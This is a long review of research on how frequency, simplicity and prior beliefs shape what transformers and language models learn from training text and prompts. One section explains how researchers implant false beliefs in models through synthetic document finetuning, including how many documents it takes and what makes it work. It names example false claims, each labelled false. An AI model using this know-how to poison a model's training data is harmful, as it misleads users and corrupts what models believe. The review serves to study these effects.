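In the Markov experiment, half the training sequences came from each order, so the prior favoured neither. If only one sequence in ten were simple, the prior odds would be nine to one against the simple rule, which would lower its log odds by ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. After about 30 symbols of a simple sequence, the evidence for the simple rule would average about 2 nats, roughly enough to offset the prior, and an ideal learner would be close to undecided. After 300 symbols, the evidence would be about 25 nats and the prior would hardly matter.

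Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured how accurately transformers learn such priors. They trained one transformer on flips of coins whose chance of heads was always 20% or 80%, and another on flips of coins with every possible bias. On coins of the first kind, the first transformer needed 2.293 fewer bits than the second to encode 256 flips. Exact Bayesian predictors with the same two priors differed by 2.290 bits.

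Deora and colleagues varied the share of simple sequences in training from 10% to 90%. The transformer learned to use the simple rule for simple sequences even when they were rare. As their share rose, the transformer took longer to learn the complex rule, and when the imbalance was large, it tended to treat complex (order-3) sequences as if they were simple (order-1).

That failure probably happened because the transformer had not yet learned to use three symbols of memory. When 10% of the training sequences are complex, a training step with 32 sequences includes only about three of them. Doubling the number of sequences per step helped, which fits this explanation. A prior of nine to one can't explain the failure, because a typical order-3 sequence of 300 symbols provides tens of nats of evidence against the simple rule. In this experiment, frequency therefore set a prior that a few dozen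 symbols could overturn, and it also affected whether the transformer learned the complex rule at all.

Network size had a similar effect. In one comparison, the smallest transformer learned the simple rule but never the complex one, while larger transformers learned both, and learned faster. LSTMs, an older type of network, needed much more capacity than transformers to reliably choose the right order.

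### Giving new rules to language models

Outside researchers can't control how often a rule appears in a commercial model's training text, so tests on such models are harder to interpret. Deora and colleagues gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, labeled strings of five to seven bits. In one kind of prompt, two rules each fit every label: copy the first bit, or take the majority value of three bits. GPT-4 then had to label a new string for which the rules disagreed. Over 50 prompts, its answers mostly followed the first bit. When the examples fit only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with that rule.

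Both rules fit every ambiguous example perfectly, so the preference must come from the prior. That prior could equally reflect simplicity or frequency, since text probably contains more lists where a label repeats the first item than lists where it gives the majority value of three items. The simple rule also always used the first position, so the preference could be a habit of relying on the first item. Testing a simple rule that copies the fourth bit would help distinguish that habit from a preference for simple rules.

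*Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024) tested a wider range of rules. A prompt introduced an invented word, "bnik", and gave 20 examples of its use, half of them positive. In one example, there might be 15 apples, of which Alice has 10, and this counts as "bnik of the apples". The model then had to judge a new case. The researchers measured a concept's complexity by the number of operators in its shortest formula, written in a small logical language they defined. "Less than 5" needs one operator and "between 5 and 10" needs three.

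The experiment tested 18 concepts at each of five levels of complexity, with 1,000 prompts per concept, on models released in 2024. From the lowest level to the highest, average accuracy fell from 90% to 74% for Qwen2-72B and from 83% to 66% for the smaller Gemma 2-9B. It also fell for the two other models. The correlations between accuracy and complexity were between −0.85 and −0.96, but each was calculated from only five averages, and the one for Qwen2-72B narrowly missed statistical significance.

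This is weaker evidence of a preference than the Markov experiment. A model may do worse on complex concepts because they are harder to work out, even if it doesn't favour simple ones when both fit. The experiment also doesn't control for frequency. The word "bnik" is new, but people talk about "less than half" far more often than about "less than a fifth or more than three quarters", so the concepts with short formulas are probably also the more familiar ones.

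One comparison does hold the formula's length constant. In the thesis *Complexity of In-Context Concept Learning in Language Models*, Wang (2025) tested the model K2-65B on "more than" and "less than" a given proportion, which need the same number of operators. The model was more accurate on "more than" at all five training stages tested, and the gap tended to be larger at the earlier stages. Wang suggests that "less than" may contain a hidden negation, which would make it more complex in a different logical language. Frequency is another possible explanation, because "more than" is more common in English. Comparing many such pairs might show which explanation is right, but counting these two phrases in K2-65B's training text wouldn't be enough.

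Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) tested newer models in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*. The prompt described a function that matches each number from 0 to 15 with a different output, and listed a few values, such as f(3) = 9. The hidden pattern was that numbers swap places in pairs, so f(9) must be 3. There are about two million ways to pair up 16 numbers, but 21 trillion ways to match them with outputs without that restriction. In one worked example, five observations that include two confirmed swaps multiply the odds of pairing over unrestricted matching by 244.

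The researchers used each model's answers to infer the probability it assigned to the swapping pattern, then compared this with the Bayesian answer. The average error was 0.18 for GPT-4o, 0.29 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.004 for a small transformer trained on this task. But the Bayesian answer assumes that half of all functions are swaps. That was true of the small transformer's training data, but the language models were not given this information. A model with a prior of one swap in 1,000 functions would be right to give the pattern a probability of only 20% after evidence favoring it by 244 to one. Some of the error may therefore come from a different prior, and some from the rough methods needed to extract probabilities from commercial models.

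Asking the models to think step by step didn't help. GPT-4o was then right 9% of the time, compared with 21% when it predicted the next token immediately and about 6% for guessing. Its reasoning correctly limited the output to unused numbers but missed the swaps. Elmoznino and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on another unfamiliar task, predicting the feedback on new guesses in the code-breaking game Mastermind from examples in the prompt. It did worse than a baseline that used only how often each kind of feedback had occurred in those examples.

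The newest model in any of these tests is Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, so the tests are a poor guide to how well current systems find such rules.

### Whether the razor is built in or learned

Deora and colleagues suggest that a preference for the simplest sufficient rule may be inherent to transformers trained on varied tasks, though their results point mainly to the varied tasks as the cause. When they trained a transformer only on order-3 chains, it used three symbols of memory even for order-1 sequences. Transition tables filled in at random almost never have nine identical rows, so this training gave the simple rule a negligible prior probability. A transformer trained only on the complex regression tasks likewise kept using all the inputs.

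The transformer trained on orders 1 and 3 also had trouble with orders it had never seen. For order-4 sequences, it used the previous three symbols. For order-2 sequences, the simplest sufficient rule uses the previous two symbols, but the transformer's predictions fell between those based on two-symbol counts and those based on three-symbol counts, without closely matching either. A general preference for the fewest sufficient parameters should have led it to use order 2.

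Feder and Urbanke found that a transformer can keep a wrong assumption from its training however much evidence it receives. They trained it on sequences in which every symbol stood for a pair of values and each value followed an independent chain, then tested it on sequences with scrambled symbols, for which the assumption of independence was false. A Bayesian predictor that couldn't give up the assumption would indefinitely do about 2.24 bits per symbol worse than one that knew the true probabilities. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer was doing 2.31 bits per symbol worse than the predictor that knew the true probabilities.

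Calling the learned preference Occam's razor could also be uninformative, because any preference favors simplicity under some choice of code, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) and *Solomonoff induction* (2026) both note. The Markov experiment avoids this problem because its measure of simplicity, the number of parameters in a table, doesn't depend on the training mix. When only a tenth of the training sequences were simple, a code fitted to the mix would have given the complex order the shorter codeword, but the transformer still used the simple rule for simple sequences.

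The architecture still limits which rules a transformer can choose from. In another experiment, Dalal and colleagues trained small transformers to recognise rules that shift every number by the same amount, wrapping around at 16. There are only 16 such shifts, and three consistent examples favour them by 210 to one over an arbitrary matching. The transformers recognised the shifts when each symbol always stood for the same number. When the researchers reassigned the symbols for every sequence and put a key at the start, the transformers never learned to recognise the shifts, even with 112 times as many parameters. They learned the swapping rule, which needs no arithmetic, with or without fixed meanings. So a transformer can fail to choose a rule with a very short description because it can't detect the rule. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) describes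 how a transformer selects a rule internally as an open question.

A built-in preference for simplicity may also act earlier, by shaping how a transformer learns to use its prompts. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on sequences of coloured balls drawn from a fixed collection of urns. A transformer can memorise the urns and work out which one a sequence came from, or it can estimate the proportions of colours from the sequence itself, which works for any urn. Memorising gives better predictions on the training urns, but it becomes more complex with each urn added.

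The transformers memorised when there were few urns and used the general strategy when there were many. For numbers in between, they started with the general strategy and switched to memorising after more training. The researchers could predict this behaviour almost perfectly by assuming that training weighs each strategy's accuracy against its complexity, with three adjustable quantities fitted to the results. On this account, the general strategy has an early advantage because it is simpler, but repeated exposure to the same urns eventually outweighs that advantage.

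## Models trained on contradictory text

None of the training text in the previous section was false. Deora and colleagues mixed simple rules with complex ones, but each sequence followed the rule that had generated it. Language models' usual training text, by contrast, often gives both right and wrong answers to the same question. A preference for simplicity could help a model tell them apart if right answers follow from a few rules and mistakes don't.

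In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this on small transformers. A program wrote 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, and gave each problem two step-by-step solutions, one right and one wrong. For example, the right solution for 3(2x + 5) − 4x expands it to 6x + 15 − 4x and simplifies that to 2x + 15. In one version of the training text, each wrong solution contains a random mistake, so this one might end in 2x + 11. In another, all wrong solutions to the same type of problem follow the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5.

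Each problem has exactly one right and one wrong solution, so neither is more frequent in the text. The errors differ in whether a short rule can generate them. The false rule for brackets is about as short as the true one, so a preference for short descriptions favours neither. Random mistakes follow no such rule, so a model would have to memorise them one by one. Krestnikov therefore expected the models to favour correct answers over random errors but not over consistent ones.

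### Why beating one wrong answer proves little

Researchers usually test for such a preference by showing the model a right answer and a wrong one and checking which it finds more probable. Suppose a mistake could take any of 12 forms, the average in this text, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 equally among the 12 errors, so each gets about 0.04. The correct solution is then 12 times as probable as any single error, even though the model has only reproduced the frequencies in its training text. With N possible errors, each gets 0.5/N, so the correct solution is more probable than any single error whenever N is at least two.

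Krestnikov's solution is to add up the probabilities of all the errors that the program could have written:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(error 1) + … + P(error N)]

A model that only matches frequencies scores 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.500, however many errors there are. It also scores 0.500 if it has memorised which error came with each problem, because it then gives that error the whole 0.5. Only a score above this frequency-matching baseline is evidence that the model favours correct answers for some reason other than their frequency. The method needs a complete list of possible errors, which is easy to produce for generated mathematics and almost impossible for ordinary prose.

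### Random errors and consistent ones

The table shows how much the choice of test matters. All figures are averages over four training runs, and the last column includes only problems whose right and wrong solutions have the same length.

| Parameters | Random errors: pairs in which the correct answer is ahead | Random errors: share against the one error in the text | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Consistent false rule: share |
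|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 65.5% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 76.0% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 80.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 77.6% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct answer got 59.0% of the probability against random errors, or odds of about 1.4 to one. This preference is real but modest, and the usual tests would have made it look three or four times as large. With a second set of texts, in which each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution, the figure was 59.4%.

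The low shares for the smaller models don't mean that they favoured mistakes, because small models give some probability to strings that never occurred in their training text, and this probability is included in the sum over all possible errors. In a similar test, a model with 3.5 million parameters that had seen only correct solutions gave those solutions a share of 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for a model with 86 million. A weak preference for the truth could therefore go unnoticed in the smallest models. On the second set of texts, the preference was visible in models with 12 million parameters or more.

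When the false solutions followed a consistent rule, the correct answer got about half the probability at every model size. The figures were slightly lower, from 43.5% to 48.8%, when the comparison was not limited to solutions of equal length, because the false solutions tended to be shorter and models assign more probability to shorter strings.

Krestnikov found similar results with 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. When the false versions replaced names consistently, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo, models ranked the true paragraph above the false one in only 46% to 49% of pairs. The corrected test was not possible for random replacements because they allow too many false paragraphs to list.

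The number of different errors also matters when a model has to write an answer. Krestnikov had the models solve 500 problems by always choosing the most probable next character. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of them, and models trained with the consistent false rule solved 35.5%. Matching frequencies could produce this gap without any preference for the truth. If half of all documents give the right answer and the rest disagree with one another, the right answer is the most common one, so a model that matches frequencies will give it. If the rest all make the same mistake, the wrong answer is just as common as the right one.

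### Longer false rules

If the models favoured correct answers because those answers compress well, they should give a false rule less probability the longer its description is. The first version of Krestnikov's paper argued that they do. Its main evidence came from texts with several false rules for each type of problem, where each wrong solution followed one of the rules at random. With one false rule, a model with 3.5 million parameters ranked the correct answer higher in 47% of pairs. The figure rose to 79% with two false rules and 90% with ten.

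But the corrected share was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two, and it fell to 38.7% with ten. The jump had come from dividing the same probability among more errors, and Krestnikov withdrew the argument.

A cleaner experiment used a single false rule and changed only its length. The rule adds a number from a fixed table to a product:

a × b + T[|a| mod L]

The false rule adds a number from T, a table of L entries, to the correct product. The remainder when a is divided by L determines which entry is used. If that entry is 3, the rule makes 7 × 8 equal 59. A 64-entry table takes longer to describe than a one-entry table, but the calculation is otherwise the same. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share of the probability, compared with only the one error in the text, rose from 55.6% with one entry to 71.8% with 64. Compared with every error the table could have produced for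 that problem, its share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. A model that hasn't fully learned a long table spreads its probability over many entries, so the one error in the text receives less of it.

The preference for correct answers therefore doesn't grow with the description length of the false rule, at least over this range. In the current version of the paper, Krestnikov now describes compression as an interpretation of the results, not a mechanism that the experiments measured. Krestnikov also withdraws the claims that consistent errors do slightly better than the truth and that the preference for correct answers appears at every model size.

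The table with one entry is also an exception to the main finding. It is a single consistent rule, since it adds the same number every time, but the correct answer still got more than half the probability at every model size, from 55.6% at 86 million parameters to 62.6% at 3.5 million. This rule makes only the first multiplication wrong and leaves the rest of the solution correct, whereas the other false rules apply throughout. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference, so it is unclear which other false rules would leave a model favoring the correct answer.

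### Errors that the model can predict

Krestnikov then kept the list of possible errors fixed, at 17 or 18 per problem, and changed how the training text chose among them. In some texts the choice was random. In others it depended on digits in the problem, so a model could learn to predict which error would appear. These models had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, and the test problems were new to them. The results for 474 million parameters were:

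| How the text chose the error | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% |
| By the sum of two last digits | 49.2% |
| By the sum of three last digits | 48.8% |
| One consistent false rule, with a single possible error | 49.9% |
| No errors in the text | 97.2% |

The larger models gave similar results wherever Krestnikov tested them. When the model could easily predict the error, the correct answer fell below the baseline.

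The models still gave the correct answer more probability than the error that the digit selected, with an average share of 65.1% when only those two answers are compared. Together, the two averages imply that the model gave very roughly 43% to the correct answer, a quarter to the selected error and a third to errors that the digit had not selected. Krestnikov points out that a model with less confidence in its arithmetic would also score below the baseline, and the texts with random and predictable errors didn't contain the same problems. A predictable error also takes less space to store than a random one, so the result is compatible with a compression-based explanation but doesn't establish it.

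The design of the network may matter too. Against random errors, a 413-million-parameter model with the 2019 GPT-2 architecture gave the correct answer only 51.2% of the time, while a more modern design of almost the same size did so 56.8% of the time. Even the largest of these models is small by commercial standards, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

### When false solutions outnumber true ones

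The experiments described so far used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Krestnikov also varied the proportions, using models with 3.5 million parameters and a consistent false rule. When 60% of the solutions were false, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 72% of pairs. This rose to 85% when 70% were false, and to 90% when 80% were false. Each problem had only one possible error, so these figures aren't affected by probability being split among many errors.

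These figures measure how often the false answer was ahead, not how far ahead it was. A model that matched frequencies perfectly would put the more common answer ahead in every pair, even at 51 to 49. The 72% therefore suggests that the model followed the frequencies imprecisely, and isn't evidence that it exaggerated the more common answer's lead.

Krestnikov trained models with 86 million parameters on texts with one, two or four random errors for each correct solution, so that correct solutions made up 50%, 33% or 20% of the total. The models assigned the correct solutions 56%, 45% and 36% of the probability, or 57%, 41% and 31% among solutions of equal length. Correct solutions therefore received more probability than their share of the training text, and the gap widened as errors became more common. Each figure comes from only two training runs.

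### False statements about facts a model already knows

Krestnikov trained models from scratch on true and false solutions together. A commercial model has usually trained on a lot of text about a subject before it encounters a new false claim, so its earlier training might protect it against the claim.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, studied this in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They paired each of 52 well-established facts, such as that the cheetah is the fastest-running animal, with one plausible false alternative, in this case the tiger. They then continued training the models on statements of the facts and the false alternatives, written in styles such as news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries, and varied the share of statements that were false.

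When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half the statements were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. Typically, 25% to 35% of responses matched neither the true nor the false answer. Among the rest, false answers made up very roughly 10%, 40%, and 80% or more at the three levels. So the models came fairly close to matching the frequencies in the new text, with perhaps a slight bias toward the answers they had learned earlier.

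As false statements became more common in the training text, the share of unclear responses stayed about the same. False answers were therefore replacing correct ones without making the models noticeably more uncertain. Individual answers also tended to flip suddenly after remaining stable for a long time.

This was a harsh test, because the new training text contained only statements about the chosen facts. Each fact also had only one false alternative, so the falsehoods were as consistent as Krestnikov's false rules.

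### Implanting a claim with thousands of documents

Researchers who study AI safety sometimes want a model to hold a false belief, for example to see how it behaves when it thinks nobody is monitoring it. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this. Researchers write a detailed account of a world in which the false claim is true, and a language model uses it to produce thousands of documents, such as textbooks and news articles, that all support the claim. The researchers then continue training the target model on these documents as if they were ordinary text.

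Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they usually trained the model on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

To see how many documents the method needs, the researchers also tried 500, 2,000 and 10,000. The model typically began to favor the false claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000, it gave the false answer to most direct questions about the more plausible claims. For the least plausible claims, adding documents continued to make the method more effective.

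Five million tokens is a tiny fraction of the trillions used to pretrain a large model. The usual baking temperature had presumably appeared many times in the model's training text, so counting how often each temperature appeared there would be a poor way to predict which one the model gives. The false documents had the advantage of coming last, in a stage of training where almost nothing contradicted them.

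The count also leaves out differences in what the documents contain. Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training constant but repeated a smaller set of documents more often. For plausible claims, this worked just as well. For one very implausible claim, the model gave the false answer to open-ended questions 80% of the time when trained on 40,000 different documents, but 50% of the time when trained on 2,000.

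Another comparison kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how varied they were. Paraphrases of a single text were enough to make the model repeat the claim when asked about it directly. But the model was much more likely to apply the claim elsewhere, such as when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, if the documents came from many different prompts.

The apparent authority of the documents made little difference. The model absorbed the claim about equally well whether the researchers rewrote the documents to attribute it to real institutions, invented ones or no identifiable source. Replacing technical vocabulary with everyday language weakened the effect somewhat on some tests. It mattered more that the documents stated the claim clearly and agreed with the account of the imaginary world. Making low-quality documents more consistent with that account substantially increased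 the model's acceptance of the claim, while making them more realistic had a much smaller effect.

This fits Krestnikov's finding that models don't resist consistent falsehoods, although the experiments are quite different. A closer test would train a large model on 40,000 documents that each give a different wrong temperature for baking cakes. If Krestnikov's result applies there too, those documents should be far less effective at replacing 350°F with any particular alternative.

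### Plausible and implausible claims

Slocum and colleagues sorted the claims in their experiments into four groups. The first contained invented events from after the model's training text ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. The second contained plausible but false events from before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. The third contained subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air or, in their shorter summary of the work, that children dream in black and white. The fourth contradicted basic knowledge, such as by claiming that gravity follows an inverse-cube law.

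The model usually continued to accept claims in the first three groups when challenged. The researchers told it that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles, but this reduced its acceptance of the claims only slightly. The model also held its position in debates with another model that pointed out contradictions. But when the same claims came from instructions in the prompt, it often abandoned them under pressure.

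Longer reasoning didn't help much either. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model that the researchers had trained in the same way, mentioned in one response that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. The tests limited reasoning to 1,200 tokens because the model repeated itself beyond that, so they provide little evidence about newer models that can reason productively for much longer.

Wang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, after training on documents about inverse-cube gravity, used the false law to solve a physics problem. But when they showed it descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the inverse-square law. Across their groups of claims, the less plausible the false claims were, the less often models sided with them in such comparisons. Repetition had changed the model's default answer, but the model could still recover the old one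 when it compared the two.

Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which claims they would succeed in implanting. Before implanting any, they measured the probability that the model assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation among the 24 claims. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, on a scale of one to ten, were much less predictive.

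A belief that starts with a low probability can still move a lot. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports a small experiment with two Llama 3 models, in which the researcher estimated the models' beliefs from their internal activations. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the estimated probability of the false claim about cakes rose from 9% to 47%, while that of a claim about a newly discovered dwarf planet rose from 85% to 94%. Among related statements, the largest increases were also among those that had started with low probabilities.

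One reason may be that the training procedure makes larger adjustments after worse predictions. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) reports that after a model learned from a single text that vermilion is the colour of joy, it also described human skin, polluted water and sand as vermilion. The lower the probability a model gave a new word before training, the more the word tended to appear in unrelated answers.

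These experiments provide better evidence about frequency and prior plausibility than about simplicity. An inverse-cube law is as short as an inverse-square law, and 450°F is as short as 350°F, so a preference for short statements can't explain why one of these false claims is harder to train into the model than the other. A more likely explanation is that the inverse-square law is connected to much else the model has learned, such as facts about orbits and tides, whereas few other facts depend on the temperature for baking a cake. If so, inverse-cube gravity is harder to learn because the model would also have to change many related statements or learn exceptions that preserve them.

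Krestnikov's small models may show the same effect. When solutions that used a consistent false rule also included checks against other kinds of mathematics, the models ranked the correct answer higher in 61% to 71% of pairs, compared with about half without the checks. But Krestnikov didn't calculate the corrected share for this experiment, so some or all of the improvement could come from probability being split among several possible errors.

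## Frequent answers that displace correct ones

In the previous section, models often learned a false claim when their training text repeated it consistently. Frequency can also lead to errors when nothing in the training text is false and the prompt contains everything needed to work out the answer.

Shift ciphers, for example, encode a message by moving every letter forward by the same number of places in the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?". The decoding rules for the 25 possible shifts differ only in one number, so simplicity gives little reason to favour one over another. But people use some shifts far more than others. Puzzle forums hide spoilers with a shift of 13, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is a natural choice for explaining the idea.

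McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, tested GPT-4 and four other models on these ciphers. They found that the most common shifts in a large collection of web text were 1, 3 and 13, with 13 over 100 times as common as 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded at least 50% of messages for each of these three shifts, but under 3% for any other shift.

The contrast between shifts of 2 and 3 is especially informative, because 2 would be easier than 3 if smaller shifts were easier. The result for 13 would be less convincing by itself. Since 13 is half the alphabet, shifting forward or backward gives the same result, so a model that confuses the two directions still gets the right answer. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, but its accuracy still jumped at 13.

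The same pattern appeared in arithmetic. GPT-4 was better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31, which has no common use.

### Likely and unlikely messages

McCoy and colleagues also kept the shift at 13 and varied the message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", and 13% when it was an unlikely one, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They measured likelihood with GPT-2, an older language model, instead of counting sentences in the training text.

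This comparison separates frequency from simplicity less cleanly than the comparison of shifts does, because any code fitted to ordinary text gives likely sentences short encodings.

Bayes' rule suggests why the likelihood of the message matters. A model looking for the most probable output should favour the one that maximises:

P(input | output) × P(output)

Only one message fits a given code, so the first factor should be zero for every other message, and the second factor shouldn't matter. But a model that decodes imperfectly gives some probability to wrong messages. Suppose its decoding favours "chanted" over "changed" by 100 to 1, but "changed" is 1,000 times as probable in the sentence. The model will then favour "changed" by 10 to 1.

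GPT-4 made exactly this substitution in a sentence about names that people had chanted for security reasons. When the researchers replaced one word of a likely sentence with an unlikely one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the likely sentence more often than they decoded the real one. (In this example a copying slip may have contributed, because "g" and "t" are 13 places apart, so leaving one letter of the coded word unchanged also produces "changed".)

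If a model can hardly decode a message, its answer depends almost entirely on the prior. When given a shift-10 encoding of a sentence about a university professor, GPT-4 answered "To be or not to be, that is the question" and continued the speech.

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tried to measure the prior over shifts directly. They asked three small models which shift had produced a string of random letters, a question with no right answer. Every model favoured some shifts over others, and Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one. The researchers suggest that this might reflect the fame of Caesar's cipher. Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely and leaned more towards large shifts, which the cipher's fame doesn't explain.

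### Reasoning models and later tests

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) then tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, they report that its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

For o1, the difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. To check whether the tasks had become too easy to show a difference, the researchers made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12 when the message was not likely. Even where accuracy was nearly equal, o1 used far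 more reasoning tokens for the rare shift, which may have made up for having less training on it.

In a newer test covering all 25 shifts, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, gave models encoded seven-letter words and a plain instruction to reason step by step. The reasoning model o3-mini decoded 94% to 98% of the words, depending on how much reasoning it did, and GPT-4o decoded 80%. A model that could handle only the three common shifts would have scored at most 12%, so these models had a much more general method than GPT-4 had shown. But the words came from the most probable of five groups prepared for *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), so the test doesn't show whether models still make more errors when the correct answer is unlikely.

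Other recent tests suggest that language models might favor frequently written answers. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) asked models to restore scrambled expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The models restored 30% of the frequent expressions and 10% of the rare ones. Frequency still predicted success after the researchers controlled for grammar and the degree of scrambling.

*FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested how well language models judge grammar when the same sentence structures contain common or rare words. For one passive construction, average accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 91% with common words to 76% with the rarest. This may be partly because a model that has seldom seen a verb has not learned whether it can be passive. The effect also depended on the construction and the method. When the researchers compared the probabilities models gave to sentences, accuracy on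 one causative construction stayed at 74%.

### Common words in inferences

Frequency can also affect whether a model accepts a conclusion. In a standard inference test, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't.

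In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023), McKenna, Li and colleagues tested whether models accept a hypothesis more readily when its verb phrase is more common than the premise's. They replaced each premise's verb phrase with a random one, so that almost no premise entailed its hypothesis. They also replaced names with placeholders such as "location X", so that models couldn't rely on remembered facts about Texas or George Bush. They estimated word frequencies from Google's counts of words in books and left out pairs with similar frequencies.

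The models wrongly accepted the hypothesis more often when it used the more common wording, 1.6 times as often for LLaMA-65B, 1.8 times for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 times for PaLM-540B. A manual check found that about 10% of the random premises did entail their hypotheses, but this is unlikely to explain differences this large.

With real names, remembered claims had a similar effect. The three models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to wrongly accept a hypothesis when they had separately judged it to be true. This could be an effect of textual frequency, but the evidence comes from asking the models about each claim, not from counting the claims in training text.

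*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) updated the work on word frequency with four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It split a set of inferences into those where word frequency pointed to the right answer and those where it pointed to the wrong one, then scored each model on how well its confidence separated valid inferences from invalid ones. Scores were 8 to 14 points lower when frequency pointed to the wrong answer, and the largest model had the largest drop. After further training on inferences, the difference grew to 16 to 25 points, because the training had mostly helped where frequency pointed to the right answer.

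Frequency is often a good guide here because general words tend to be more common than specific ones. Whispering is a kind of talking, so "X whispers to Y" entails "X talks to Y". Cheng, Wang and Steedman found that in a dictionary-like database of such pairs, the general verbs were about three times as common as the specific ones.

This makes the results harder to interpret, because a more general statement is true in more situations. A model might accept "X talked to Y" more readily than "X whispered to Y" because it is more likely to be true. Neither study controlled for generality. Comparing near-synonyms, such as "buy" and "purchase", would do so while still varying frequency.

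### Famous rivers and tall mountains

Questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" avoid this problem because neither answer is simpler or more general than the other. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models such questions about rivers, mountains, cities, chilli peppers and six other kinds of thing. They also asked each model separately for the underlying figures, to check whether its answers matched its own numbers.

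The models would have been right more often if they had compared their own figures. For example, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B gave more accurate figures than some much larger models but did worse at comparing.

To find out what else influenced the answers, the researchers built a set of questions in which the more popular entity, measured by page views, had the higher value exactly half the time. They balanced three other features in the same way: the order of the names, how closely each name was associated with words like "longest", and whether the model's own figures gave the right ranking.

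Models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the more popular entity had the higher value. For example, if accuracy was 60% when the less popular entity had the higher value, it would be 66% to 75% when the more popular one did. The order of the names mattered more. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct answer was in the position it chose more often.

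Popularity affected the answers of models of every size, but larger models made better use of their own figures. A simple formula based on popularity, order and word association predicted the smallest models' answers better than their own figures did. For the largest models, with up to 32 billion parameters, the figures were usually the better predictor.

Reasoning step by step raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 percentage points. It also raised the share of answers that matched the figures the models had given separately by about the same amount, though answers still often contradicted those figures. In some of the written reasoning, the models settled on an answer before giving any numbers, then produced numbers to support it. The researchers also limited reasoning to 1,024 tokens, which sometimes ran out before the model answered.

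### Counting words in the training text

Page views only roughly indicate how often something appears in a model's training text, because a subject can attract many readers without being written about often. Researchers can count appearances directly only when the developer publishes that text.

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on arithmetic in an early study of this kind, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. Given two worked examples, the model was 78 percentage points more accurate at multiplication when the first number was among the most common tenth in its training text than when it was among the least common tenth. For addition, the difference was 17 points.

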